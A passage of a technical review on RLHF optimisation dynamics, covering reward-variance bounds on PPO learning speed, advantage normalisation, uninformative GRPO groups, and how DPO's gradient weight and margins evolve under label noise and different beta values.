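Here $L$ is the response length in tokens, and $s(x)$ is the standard deviation of the reward under the current policy. $K$ measures how much a small parameter change can move the scores from which the model computes its token probabilities. The average reward doesn't appear in the bound, so the gradient is small when all responses to a prompt get nearly the same reward, whether that reward is high or low.

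The policy gradient is the average of $(r-J)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over responses. For a softmax model, the norm of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is at most $\sqrt2\,LK$, and the average size of $r-J$ is at most $s(x)$. The norm of the policy gradient is therefore at most $\sqrt2\,LK\,s(x)$, which is tighter than the published bound.

The 2023 paper extends the result to PPO's clipped objective by bounding how much its gradient can differ from the plain policy gradient once the policy has moved, but the proof uses unnormalised advantages.

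Razin and colleagues then ran PPO with two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many prompts had almost no reward variance and a low average reward. One of these, NarrativeQA, asks questions about a passage, but the pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering, so its responses all received similarly low rewards. Across these prompts, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of the reward and the later change in average reward was 0.48 for PPO, but only 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on reference answers.

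To rule out poor exploration as the cause of this correlation, the team built small classification tasks in which they could compute the exact gradient over every possible answer. This removed the dependence on sampling, since a policy that samples only a few responses may miss the good ones. Training on the reward still made very slow progress on inputs with low reward variance, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward.

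On NarrativeQA, PPO with default settings reached an average training reward of 0.10. The usual fixes made this worse. Higher learning rates gave at most 0.05, and a higher sampling temperature or a bonus for varied output gave at most 0.08. Adding a supervised phase before PPO raised the reward to 0.54. When that phase used only 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the steps, PPO still reached 96% of the reward it achieved after the full phase.

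PPO-based RLHF normally starts from a supervised model, so the worst of these cases should occur less often. The 2023 experiments also did not include rewards learned from human preferences, so they did not show how much the problem matters for RLHF.

### Why an accurate reward model can still teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, took up that question. Their main theorem gives a minimum for $t_g$, the training time needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by an amount $g$:

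$$t_g\;\ge\;\frac{\min\{1-e^{-g/9},\;1-e^{-7/(3\beta)}\}}{8L^2K^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\mathrm{Var}(r\mid x)]\big)^{1/3}}.$$

The variance is computed over the reward model's scores under the initial policy and averaged over the training prompts. $L$ is now the maximum response length, and $K$ is the largest value that the earlier $K$ takes up to time $t_g$. Without a KL penalty, the term with $\beta$ in the minimum is 1.

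The minimum applies to any reward with values between −1 and 1, including the true reward, which measures what people actually want. If training on the reward model's scores barely changes the parameters, no other measure of quality can change much either.

The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, with no clipping or advantage normalisation. Razin and colleagues prove it by showing that when the reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well as the gradient. The gradient therefore can't grow quickly once training begins, and the policy takes a long time to leave the flat region around its starting point.

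The bound is loose. The guaranteed minimum training time grows only with the cube root of the reduction in variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises it only tenfold. In the two-response example, lowering the starting probability from 0.1 to 0.001 cuts the variance by a factor of about 90, which raises the guaranteed minimum by a factor of 4.5, but training actually becomes 76 times slower. $K$ could also grow during training and offset some of the effect, although there is little sign of this in the paper's experiments.

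Developers usually judge reward models by accuracy, the share of response pairs they rank correctly. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. A reward model that scores three summaries 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in the right order is perfectly accurate on them, but the variance of its scores is close to zero.

Razin and colleagues turn this into a second theorem, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible response. For any initial policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes improvement arbitrarily slow, while some almost completely inaccurate one raises the true reward much faster. The inaccurate model works because it scores one good response far above all others. The time needed to raise the true reward with this model is at most proportional to one over that response's initial probability, much as in the two-response example. The theorem only establishes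 that such reward models exist, and Razin and colleagues stress that accurate reward models are not inherently bad for training.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that separates excellent summaries from good ones may give nearly equal scores to everything a weak policy writes. The best reward model for one language model can therefore be a poor choice for another.

### Experiments with learned reward models

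In the main experiment, the team trained the language model Pythia-2.8B on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the true reward in place of human judgement. The team trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the initial policy's own responses. They made a sixth by compressing the differences in the true reward while keeping its rankings. They put all the rewards on a common scale so that the variances would be comparable.

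| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned, 100% of prompts with the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate learned rewards did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed, as the policy began to exploit the reward models' errors.

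After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. An average of variance and accuracy correlated better with the gain in the true reward, at 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, so their exact values mean little. Among the five learned ones, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses also rise together. The compressed reward is more convincing evidence that variance matters, because it has perfect accuracy and the policy still learns slowly from it.

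Another experiment used four publicly available reward models with several Pythia and Llama policies. High variance makes the policy move faster, and RM-Gemma-2B, which had the highest variance for every policy, produced the largest gains in its own score. Because it was inaccurate, those gains did not carry over to the true reward.

### Whether normalisation solves the problem

In these experiments the policy learned through RLOO, a policy-gradient method that subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt from each response's reward, but does not divide the result by the standard deviation. PPO usually does, so one could object that normalisation restores the signal lost when the reward gap is small.

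With exact scores and only two responses, normalising by the standard deviation of the reward removes the effect of the reward gap $\Delta r$ on the size of the gradient. If the policy gives one response probability $p$, dividing the gradient $p(1-p)\,\Delta r$ by the standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\Delta r$ leaves $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a gap of 0.001 produces the same gradient as a gap of 1. Normalisation only partly compensates when the policy strongly favours one response. At $p = 0.01$ the normalised gradient is 0.10, compared with 0.5 at $p = 0.5$.

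Learned scores contain errors, though, and these do not shrink along with the gap. Suppose "better" and "worse" now stand for two large classes of similar responses, and the reward model's score for each response includes an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. At even odds, the gradients are:

| Reward gap | Gradient before normalisation | Gradient after normalisation | Share of score variance due to error |
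| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.22 | 80% |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.025 | Over 99% |

The learning signal has a root mean square of 1 in every row, but with a gap of 0.01 it is almost entirely error. Training then needs more generated responses so that unrelated errors cancel, but this does not remove systematic errors. If the reward model slightly overrates long summaries, for example, normalisation amplifies that slight preference into a full-strength learning signal favouring length.

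Razin and colleagues similarly argue that multiplying all rewards by a constant amplifies the noise as well as the signal, and noise may dominate a gradient estimated from samples when the reward variance is low. In their preliminary experiments, scaling didn't change the trends. They suggest sampling more responses per prompt or training the reward model to leave larger gaps between responses.

Normalising over a whole batch also leaves a low-variance prompt with the same small share of the update. The same argument about Adam appears in the 2023 paper. GRPO avoids this by normalising each prompt's group separately, but doing so can amplify noise on the prompts where noise dominates.

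*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommendation task where the reward for an item is the share of human responders who named it. Suppose only one list in a group contains an item that anyone named, and only one of 40 responders named it. After division by the group's standard deviation, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. One run with this kind of scaling diverged, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. Another model trained normally once the method also controlled for length, so the failed run is a worst case.

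Some proposals change the rewards or the gradient instead. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) adjusts the rewards to increase their variance under the initial policy, and cites the 2025 theorem as proof that this speeds up training. The theorem doesn't prove this, because it only gives a minimum training time. Higher variance lowers that minimum, but training may still take much longer.

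The natural policy gradient, which corrects for the geometry of the policy's probabilities, would remove the factor $p(1-p)$. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) describes PPO with a KL penalty by an equation in which the margin changes in proportion to $\Delta r-\beta m$. This equation has the correct equilibrium, but the margin moves at the speed given by the natural policy gradient, not the ordinary one. Razin and colleagues consider the natural policy gradient impractical for large language models because it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter.

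### Groups with identical rewards

GRPO often trains on rewards from an automatic checker, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. With a success rate $p$, a group of $G$ independent responses gets identical rewards, and so teaches nothing, with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

At a success rate of 0.9, the answers are all correct or all wrong in about 43% of groups of eight, and nearly all of these groups are all correct. The share falls to 19% for groups of 16 and 3% for groups of 32.

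Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the update for a group with $k$ correct responses. It is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_+-\bar s_-\big),$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ of the correct and incorrect responses. The multiplier is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ again, with the observed success rate $k/G$ in place of $p$. The formula covers the first step after sampling and leaves out the KL penalty.

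Groups with identical rewards are common in realistic data. Bay and Yearick used the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B on 215,608 maths problems to calculate that 44% of groups of eight would have identical rewards. Drawing groups from the model's recorded answers gave 43%. About 11% of the problems had either no correct answers or no incorrect ones in 64 attempts, so larger groups would help little on those problems. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports 69% in an actual training run of Qwen3.5-9B on school-level maths problems, with groups of four.

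These percentages overstate how much learning is lost. At a success rate of 0.9, the average normalised update from groups of eight is still about 70% of what very large groups would give. Without division by the standard deviation, the average update is exactly seven-eighths of the true gradient at any success rate, because groups with mixed rewards make up for most of the updates missing from groups with identical rewards. The main drawback is the compute wasted on generating the identical groups. PPO does not have quite the same problem, because it compares each response with the value network's prediction. If that prediction is 0.9, eight correct responses each get an advantage of +0.1.

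Groups in which every response fails are more worrying, because the policy still needs to improve on those prompts. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that a group of uniformly unsafe responses gets no gradient from the reward, only from the KL penalty. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose responses all receive the same reward and samples replacements. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, this gave the fastest progress on the hardest problems but required 3.5 times as much sampling. The simulated policy had a separate parameter for each problem, so learning on one could not help with another.

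*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* instead proposes a fixed advantage of +1 for every correct response and −1 for every incorrect one. When all the responses in a group are incorrect, the update then lowers the probability of each, though it doesn't directly show what a correct response would look like.

A group with only one correct response has the opposite problem. In a group of eight, that response gets a normalised advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that a lucky guess can therefore receive a very large weight.

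A learned reward model rarely gives two different responses exactly the same score, so in RLHF, when a group of responses has almost equal scores, the gradient is usually amplified noise rather than zero.

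## How the DPO signal shrinks as pairs are learned

DPO's signal on a stored pair depends only on $\beta$ and the pair's margin. DPO has no step like PPO's advantage normalisation, which restores the size of the signal in every batch.

### The gradient and its weight

The DPO loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, the chain rule adds a factor of $\beta$, and the reference model's log-probabilities are constants. The gradient is therefore

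$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big],\qquad z=\beta m.$$

The factor $\beta\sigma(-z)$ is the DPO weight. Gradient descent raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's with equal weight. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(-z)$ is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards give to the opposite preference, so a pair gets less weight as the policy comes to agree with its label. With $\beta=0.1$:

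| Margin | Scaled margin | DPO weight | Share of the initial weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −30 | −3 | 0.095 | 191% |
| −10 | −1 | 0.073 | 146% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.027 | 54% |
| 30 | 3 | 0.005 | 9% |

The weight falls towards zero on one side only. For a pair that the policy orders wrongly, it rises towards $\beta$.

*Group Orthogonalized Policy Optimization* (Wang, 2026) gives a different formula, $\beta\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which approaches zero at both large positive and large negative margins and never exceeds $\beta/4$. This is the derivative of the sigmoid, but the loss contains the sigmoid's logarithm. The error matters for wrongly ordered pairs. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a scaled margin of −3, the formula gives 0.0045, but the true weight is 0.095. A similar expression, $\beta^2\sigma(z)\sigma(-z)$, is correct for the curvature of the loss, which does approach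 zero in both directions. The paper also presents saturation as a weakness of DPO, but its experiments compare the proposed method only with GRPO and related methods.

Because each pair's weight shrinks as the policy learns it, the pairs that the policy has not yet learned come to dominate each batch. If nine pairs in a batch have a scaled margin of 3 and one has a scaled margin of 0, that one pair has 54% of the total weight. A mislabelled pair can have even more influence. If the policy has learned the true preference and the mislabelled pair has a scaled margin of −3, its weight is 20 times that of a correctly labelled pair at +3.

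All pairs update the same parameters, so these dominant pairs also change the margins of the others, sometimes lowering them. When a learned pair's margin falls, the pair regains weight, which partly corrects the drop. Xu and colleagues tracked 50 training pairs in a run of standard DPO and found four whose margins rose above 100 and then fell back below it.

### How the margin grows over time

For a policy with only two possible responses, the margin changes one for one with the log-odds of the chosen response. With very small steps and suitable units of time, Xu and colleagues obtain

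$$\frac{dm}{dt}=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m),\qquad\text{so}\qquad e^{\beta m}+\beta m=\beta^2t+1\quad\text{when } m=0 \text{ at } t=0.$$

After a while the exponential dominates the left side, and the margin is roughly $\frac1\beta\log(\beta^2t)$. The margin never stops growing, because a wider one always lowers the DPO loss a little, but it grows only logarithmically. With $\beta=0.1$, it takes 272 units of time to reach 10, and the next three increases of 10 take 567, 1,370 and 3,551 units.

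Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that is smallest at a margin of $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a setting chosen by the developer. Its weight falls linearly with the margin and becomes negative beyond the target, much like the pull in KL-penalised PPO. The solution is

$$m(t)=\frac{1}{2\tau}\big(1-e^{-2\tau^2t}\big).$$

With $\tau=0.1$ the margin converges to 5, and it covers half the distance in about 35 units of time.

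DPO behaves differently if some labels are wrong. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them are flipped at random, with $\varepsilon$ below one half. Correct labels push the margin up with weight $\beta\sigma(-z)$ and flipped ones push it down with weight $\beta\sigma(z)$, so the average push is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\beta\sigma(-z)-\varepsilon\,\beta\sigma(z)=\beta\,\big[(1-\varepsilon)-\sigma(z)\big].$$

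This is zero when $\sigma(z)$ equals the share of correct labels, so the margin settles at

$$m^*=\frac1\beta\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, that is 29 when 5% of labels are flipped and 14 when 20% are. Flipped labels also lower IPO's target, from $1/(2\tau)$ to $(1-2\varepsilon)/(2\tau)$, but that target is finite even without them, and the speed of convergence stays the same.

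Xu and colleagues describe the change in DPO as a phase transition caused by noise. It is also the ordinary Bradley–Terry optimum in another form. When two responses differ in reward by 1, labellers prefer the worse one 27% of the time. Putting 27% into the formula gives a margin of 10, which matches the optimum $\Delta r/\beta$ for the forum-post summaries. The margin grows without limit when the label for a given comparison never varies, as would happen with an infinite reward gap.

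Real preference datasets usually contain each pair once, with one label. The averaging argument then works only if similar pairs with conflicting labels affect the same parameters. A large model that trains for many epochs could memorise every label, including the wrong ones, and keep widening each margin in the direction its label favours.

### Tests on language models

Xu and colleagues ran their main experiments on the language model Qwen3-8B, with pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to 500 competition maths problems. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and set both $\beta$ and $\tau$ to 0.1. After 2,000 steps, the DPO margin had reached 1,540, while the IPO margin fluctuated around its predicted value of 5. Six more models ended with margins between 204 and 629 under DPO and between 0.5 and 7.2 under IPO.

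These results are good evidence that DPO margins keep growing far beyond the point where IPO margins stop. The evidence that this growth is logarithmic is much weaker. The theoretical curve explains 85% of the variance in the main run. In another test with six measurements per run, a logarithmic curve fitted better than a straight line in two settings and worse in a third. Xu and colleagues call this result inconclusive. They also note that Adam changes the speed of growth, so their theory does not predict how the margin depends on the number of training steps.

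A pair's own gradient could not have produced a margin of 1,540, because with $\beta=0.1$ the pair's weight at that margin is only about $10^{-68}$. Most of the movement probably came from updates on pairs that the policy had not yet separated, which change the same parameters, and from Adam, which enlarges small gradients. The gradient norm averaged about 20 over the 2,000 steps, compared with about 1.5 for supervised fine-tuning. The norm may have declined late in training, but the high average shows that large margins on some pairs need not mean a small gradient overall.

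To connect the theory with full training, Xu and colleagues replace $\beta$ in the formulas with a fitted value, $\beta_{\text{eff}}$. They estimated it as $\beta/4.4$ from training on clean labels and kept it fixed when they flipped some of the labels:

| Labels flipped | Measured DPO margin | Formula with β = 0.1 | Formula with β/4.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1,041 | No limit | No limit |
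| 5% | 114 | 29 | 130 |
| 10% | 97 | 22 | 97 |
| 20% | 64 | 14 | 61 |

The agreement in the last column is impressive, given that they did not refit the parameter. However, the fitted value has to change with the data. It was about $\beta/1.9$ on the full set of maths problems, and there is no method yet for predicting it.

The predictions fit less well for a run on 60,000 general preference pairs. This run used SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, and added label smoothing, which on average has the same effect as flipping labels. The final margins were 21 to 36 times larger than predicted, so $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ would have to be much smaller than on the maths data to explain them. Xu and colleagues say this matches the trend they expected with dataset size, but on the maths problems $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ had moved closer to $\beta$ as the dataset grew.

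Four DPO runs on clean labels that differed only in the random seed reached margins of 152, 348, 785 and 2,219 after 1,000 steps. The lowest is not far above the 114 measured with 5% of labels flipped, so the size of the drop in the table is uncertain.

Replacing the reference model with the current policy returns every margin to 0 and every weight to $\beta/2$. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model with a frozen reference reached 50% accuracy at telling preferred from rejected maths responses. Refreshing the reference every 2,000 steps raised this to 68%, and refreshing it every 200 steps raised it to 73%. Restoring the weight could well explain the improvement, but refreshing also lets the policy drift further from its starting point, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

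Wider margins do not reliably make a better model. On problems from AIME, a harder maths competition, the correlation between margin and accuracy was about 0.13. Limiting the margin does not always improve the model either. Adding label smoothing to standard DPO lowered scores on an instruction-following benchmark by about one point on average across three models.

### Beta sets both the step size and the preference scale

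Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that lowering $\beta$ can in practice keep the policy closer to the reference model, because $\beta$ appears twice in the DPO weight $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$. In theory, a smaller $\beta$ should let the policy move further away, since $\beta$ sets the KL penalty in the shared objective.

Inside the sigmoid, $\beta$ converts a margin into a strength of preference. A margin of 10 corresponds to a 73% preference when $\beta=0.1$ and a 52% preference when $\beta=0.01$. Outside the sigmoid, $\beta$ multiplies the whole gradient, like a learning rate. If $\beta$ is reduced from 0.1 to 0.01, the margin must be ten times as large before the weight falls to the same level, but the first update under plain gradient descent is also a tenth as large.

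Every margin is 0 at the start of training, so the first gradient should be exactly proportional to $\beta$. Kruzhilov tested this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with $\beta$ between 0.0005 and 0.01, and found that gradient size divided by $\beta$ stayed constant to within about 2%.

The same experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent with one fixed learning rate. The policy moved furthest from the reference model at an intermediate $\beta$. It reached a KL divergence of 0.83 per token with $\beta=0.002$, compared with 0.54 with $\beta=0.01$, and hardly moved when $\beta$ was very small.

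A simple stopping rule reproduces this shape. Assume that training on a pair effectively ends when its weight falls below some threshold $g$, because of noise, a decaying learning rate or the end of the run. Setting $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)=g$ gives a final margin of

$$m_{\text{stop}}=\frac1\beta\log\!\Big(\frac{\beta}{g}-1\Big)\qquad\text{for }\beta>2g.$$

If $\beta$ is at most $2g$, the weight starts at or below the threshold $g$, and the policy never leaves the reference model. The final margin is largest when $\beta$ is about $4.6g$. Kruzhilov estimates $g$ at about 0.0006 in these experiments, which gives final margins of 0 for $\beta=0.001$, 424 for 0.002, 275 for 0.01 and 51 for 0.1. Because the threshold is fitted and combines the effects of several different causes, the rule is more useful for describing the measured curve than for explaining it.

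Mixing the two roles also makes DPO losses hard to compare. The loss depends only on the product $\beta m$, so a run with half the $\beta$ and twice the margin has the same loss. In one comparison, two runs used $\beta$ values of 0.01 and 0.02, with the learning rate adjusted to compensate, and had nearly identical validation losses. Their KL divergences from the reference model differed by a factor of about three, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a model judges the responses, differed by about 14 percentage points. A developer who picks $\beta$ by lowest validation loss is therefore comparing numbers on different scales.

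Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by $\beta$ and subtracting a constant. The weight becomes $\sigma(-\beta m)$, which starts at one half for every $\beta$, and the best policy stays the same. Under plain gradient descent, this is the same as dividing the learning rate by $\beta$. The change makes tuning easier but adds no new information to the updates, and benchmark scores in the experiments did not differ significantly once the learning rates matched.

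Adam's rescaling hides much of $\beta$'s effect on step size, but Kruzhilov observed weak updates at very small $\beta$ even with AdamW, a common version of Adam. At typical values such as 0.1, $\beta$ probably affects a DPO run with Adam mainly by changing how quickly the pairs saturate.

### Both methods on the same two-response problem

The two-response problem can be used to compare how fast the two methods' gradients shrink. In this comparison, the policy starts with even odds, DPO uses that starting policy as its reference, and PPO has no KL penalty. The table gives the expected gradient with respect to the log-odds of the better response, as a share of its initial value. For PPO with normalised advantages, this gradient is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, as derived for two responses with exact scores. For DPO, it is $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$, where the margin $m$ equals the log-odds.

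| Method | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, normalised advantages | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| PPO, raw advantages | 100% | 36% | 4% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 100% | 89% | 77% |
| DPO, β = 1 | 100% | 20% | 2% |

Normalised PPO's signal also shrinks as pairs are learned, and whether DPO's shrinks more depends on $\beta$. DPO keeps far more of its initial signal strength than normalised PPO at $\beta=0.1$, but far less at $\beta=1$.

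Normalisation keeps the root mean square of PPO's learning signal at 1 in every column, but the expected gradient can still shrink. At $p=0.99$, the better response gets an advantage of only +0.1, and the gradient it multiplies has also become small. The worse response gets an advantage of −9.95 but appears just once in a hundred samples.

DPO avoids this dependence on sampling because the dataset always supplies both responses. The difference is largest when the better response starts out unlikely. If its starting probability drops from 0.01 to 0.001, PPO with raw advantages takes 9.4 times as long to reach even odds, while DPO with $\beta=0.1$ takes 1.6 times as long. DPO has this benefit only if the dataset already contains the better response.

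### Why long responses change the picture

In the two-response problem, a probability of 0.99 corresponds to a margin of 4.6, so with $\beta=0.1$ the weight has fallen only slightly. Margins between real responses can be much larger because they are sums over tokens.

For the same change per token, the DPO weight shrinks more for pairs of long responses than for pairs of short ones. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every chosen token by 0.05 and lowers that of every rejected token by 0.05, so that each token becomes about 5% more or less likely. With $\beta=0.1$, two 40-token summaries then have a margin of 4, and the DPO weight is still 80% of its initial value. Two 400-token answers have a margin of 40, which reduces the weight to 3.6% of its initial value.

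If only two responses are possible, a large margin means that the policy nearly always writes the better one. With a vast number of possible responses, the margin on a pair can be large even though the policy hardly ever writes either member. For example, the two forum-post summaries started with log-probabilities of −60 for the chosen summary and −58 for the rejected one. If training moves them to −40 and −98, the margin is 60 and the weight is 0.5% of its initial value, but the chosen summary still has a probability of about $4\times10^{-18}$. The policy nearly always writes some other summary, which may or may not have improved.

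PPO would score those other summaries, so its signal can persist long after the policy has separated every pair in the original dataset. The claim that DPO's signal fades faster is therefore more plausible for long responses than it appears from the two-response table. Whether it does fade faster depends on response length, $\beta$ and the number of passes over the data, as well as on the loss function.

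### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' changes in log-probability from the reference model, so the margin can grow while both responses become less likely. Suppose the policy gives the chosen summary a log-probability of −65 and the rejected one −73. The chosen summary is about 148 times less likely than it was under the reference model, but the rejected one has fallen further, so the margin is 10 and the loss is 0.31. The loss was higher in the earlier example, at 0.44, even though the chosen summary had become more likely, rising to −57 while the rejected one fell to −61.

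A response's log-probability can also fall further than it can rise. It cannot exceed 0, so the chosen summary's can rise by at most 60, while the rejected summary's can fall without limit. Very large margins, such as the 1,540 that Xu and colleagues measured on sequences of at most 512 tokens, must therefore come largely from rejected responses becoming less likely, unless the chosen ones were extremely unlikely to begin with.

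The chosen response's probability should sometimes fall. At the optimum of the shared objective, a response's log-probability changes by $(r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x))/\beta$, where $\beta\log Z(x)$ lies between the reference model's average reward on the prompt and the highest possible reward. If the chosen response is only the better of two mediocre ones, its reward is below this level and its probability should fall. With rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 and $\beta\log Z(x)=1$, the correct changes are −5 and −15, as in the example with −65 and −73. At the optimum, the lost probability moves to better responses, but a stored pair contains no information about other responses, so the loss is the same if the probability moves to worse ones.

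#### Overlap between the responses

A single gradient step shows when the chosen response falls. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Plain gradient descent moves the parameters along $g_c-g_r$, which for a small step changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

$$\text{chosen: }\;\|g_c\|^2-g_c\!\cdot g_r,\qquad \text{rejected: }\;g_c\!\cdot g_r-\|g_r\|^2,\qquad \text{margin: }\;\|g_c-g_r\|^2.$$

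The change in the margin is never negative, but the chosen response's log-probability falls if $g_c\cdot g_r$ exceeds $\|g_c\|^2$. Xu and colleagues give this as the condition under which the margin stops being a reliable guide to the chosen response's probability. For example, if $g_c$ has length 1, $g_r$ has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.7, the chosen response's log-probability changes by −0.4, the rejected response's by −2.6 and the margin by +2.2.

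Besides overlap, the condition requires $g_r$ to have a larger norm than $g_c$. This can easily happen when the rejected response is longer or contains less likely tokens, since unlikely tokens have larger gradients. Training can worsen the problem by making the rejected tokens even less likely. In the forum-post example, both summaries might rely on the same internal features for the topic and the one-sentence style. If the rejected summary's gradient is larger along those features, the update weakens them for both summaries.

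If each response had its own adjustable score, a step on one pair would raise the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to $1-\pi(y_c)+\pi(y_r)$, which is never negative. The fall in that log-probability therefore depends on parameters shared between responses, which every language model has.

#### Where the lost probability goes

Lowering the probability of an unlikely token can also make other unlikely tokens less likely. Suppose the policy is choosing between three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and an update lowers the log-probability of the last one. A gradient step of size 0.1 on the scores changes the probabilities to 0.911, 0.047 and 0.042. The middle token becomes less likely even though no label applied to it, and the most likely token becomes more likely. If a preferred response needs the middle token in a similar context, that response may become less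 likely too. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) calls this kind of result the squeezing effect.

If the update instead lowers the likely token, which has probability 0.90, both of the others gain. PPO penalises tokens that the policy has just sampled, which are usually fairly likely. Offline DPO may penalise responses from another model, with many tokens that the policy would almost never write. Squeezing should therefore be a greater risk in offline DPO, although PPO can also penalise an unlikely token if the policy happens to sample it.

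#### Gradient imbalance

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, blame DPO's weaknesses on unequal gradients for the two responses. They differentiate the loss with respect to each response's probability and find

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}/\partial\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}/\partial\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}=-\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}.$$

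If the chosen response is twice as likely as the rejected one, the derivative with respect to the rejected response's probability is twice as large in magnitude. The formula is correct, but the imbalance comes from differentiating with respect to probabilities. The DPO gradient uses log-probabilities, for which the two derivatives are equal and opposite. The analysis also assumes that updates to different responses' scores barely overlap. In that case, a step on one pair raises the chosen response's probability, so gradient imbalance by itself doesn't explain why that probability falls.

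Ma and colleagues propose a modified loss, Balanced-DPO, which multiplies the chosen and rejected log-ratios by different factors that add up to 1. On a safety dataset, it raised a 7-billion-parameter Llama model's helpfulness score from −0.69 under DPO to 0.78 and lowered its harm score from −1.94 to −4.13. However, the improvement may come from effectively halving $\beta$. For the forum-post pair, with log-probabilities of −60 and −58, the factors are 0.49 and 0.51, which is almost the same as ordinary DPO with half the $\beta$, and the comparison includes only one DPO baseline.

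Xu and colleagues varied the rejected response's influence more directly, by multiplying its log-ratio by a factor between 0 and 1. They measured accuracy on 50 tracked problems as how often the policy gave the correct maths solution a higher log-probability than the incorrect one. Accuracy was 66% with a factor of 0, and averaged 97% with 0.5, 87% with 0.75 and 89% with standard DPO. Removing the push against rejected responses clearly reduced accuracy here. The best strength is less certain, because standard DPO ranged from 82% to 98% across three seeds, and accuracy measured this way would not show a fall in the correct solution's own probability.

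## What gradient measurements during training show

In both PPO and DPO, the learning signal multiplies a gradient whose length and direction change during training, so the signal formulas alone don't determine how a real policy moves. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, measured these gradients in DPO and PPO runs.

### Whether updates lead towards the final responses

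Wang and colleagues first trained a policy to the end and recorded its answers to a set of test prompts, always taking the most likely next token. They then went back to checkpoints from earlier in the run and computed two gradients at each one, for the training loss and for the negative log-likelihood of those final answers. Their measure is the dot product of the two:

$$G=\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}\cdot\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{final}},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{final}}=-\,\mathbb E\big[\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big],$$

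where $y'$ is the final answer to test prompt $x'$. A small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $\mathcal L_{\text{final}}$ by about $-\eta G$. A positive $G$ therefore means that the update makes the final answers more likely, and a negative $G$ means that it makes them less likely.

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on example conversations, then trained it with DPO or PPO on UltraFeedback. The test prompts came from a different dataset, about helpfulness. $G$ was positive at every checkpoint for DPO, but stayed near zero and slightly negative for PPO. They conclude that DPO behaves like supervised learning, with a stable target, while PPO keeps exploring and changing its target. They found the same pattern on Qwen3-1.7B, but reported only win rates for Llama3-8B.

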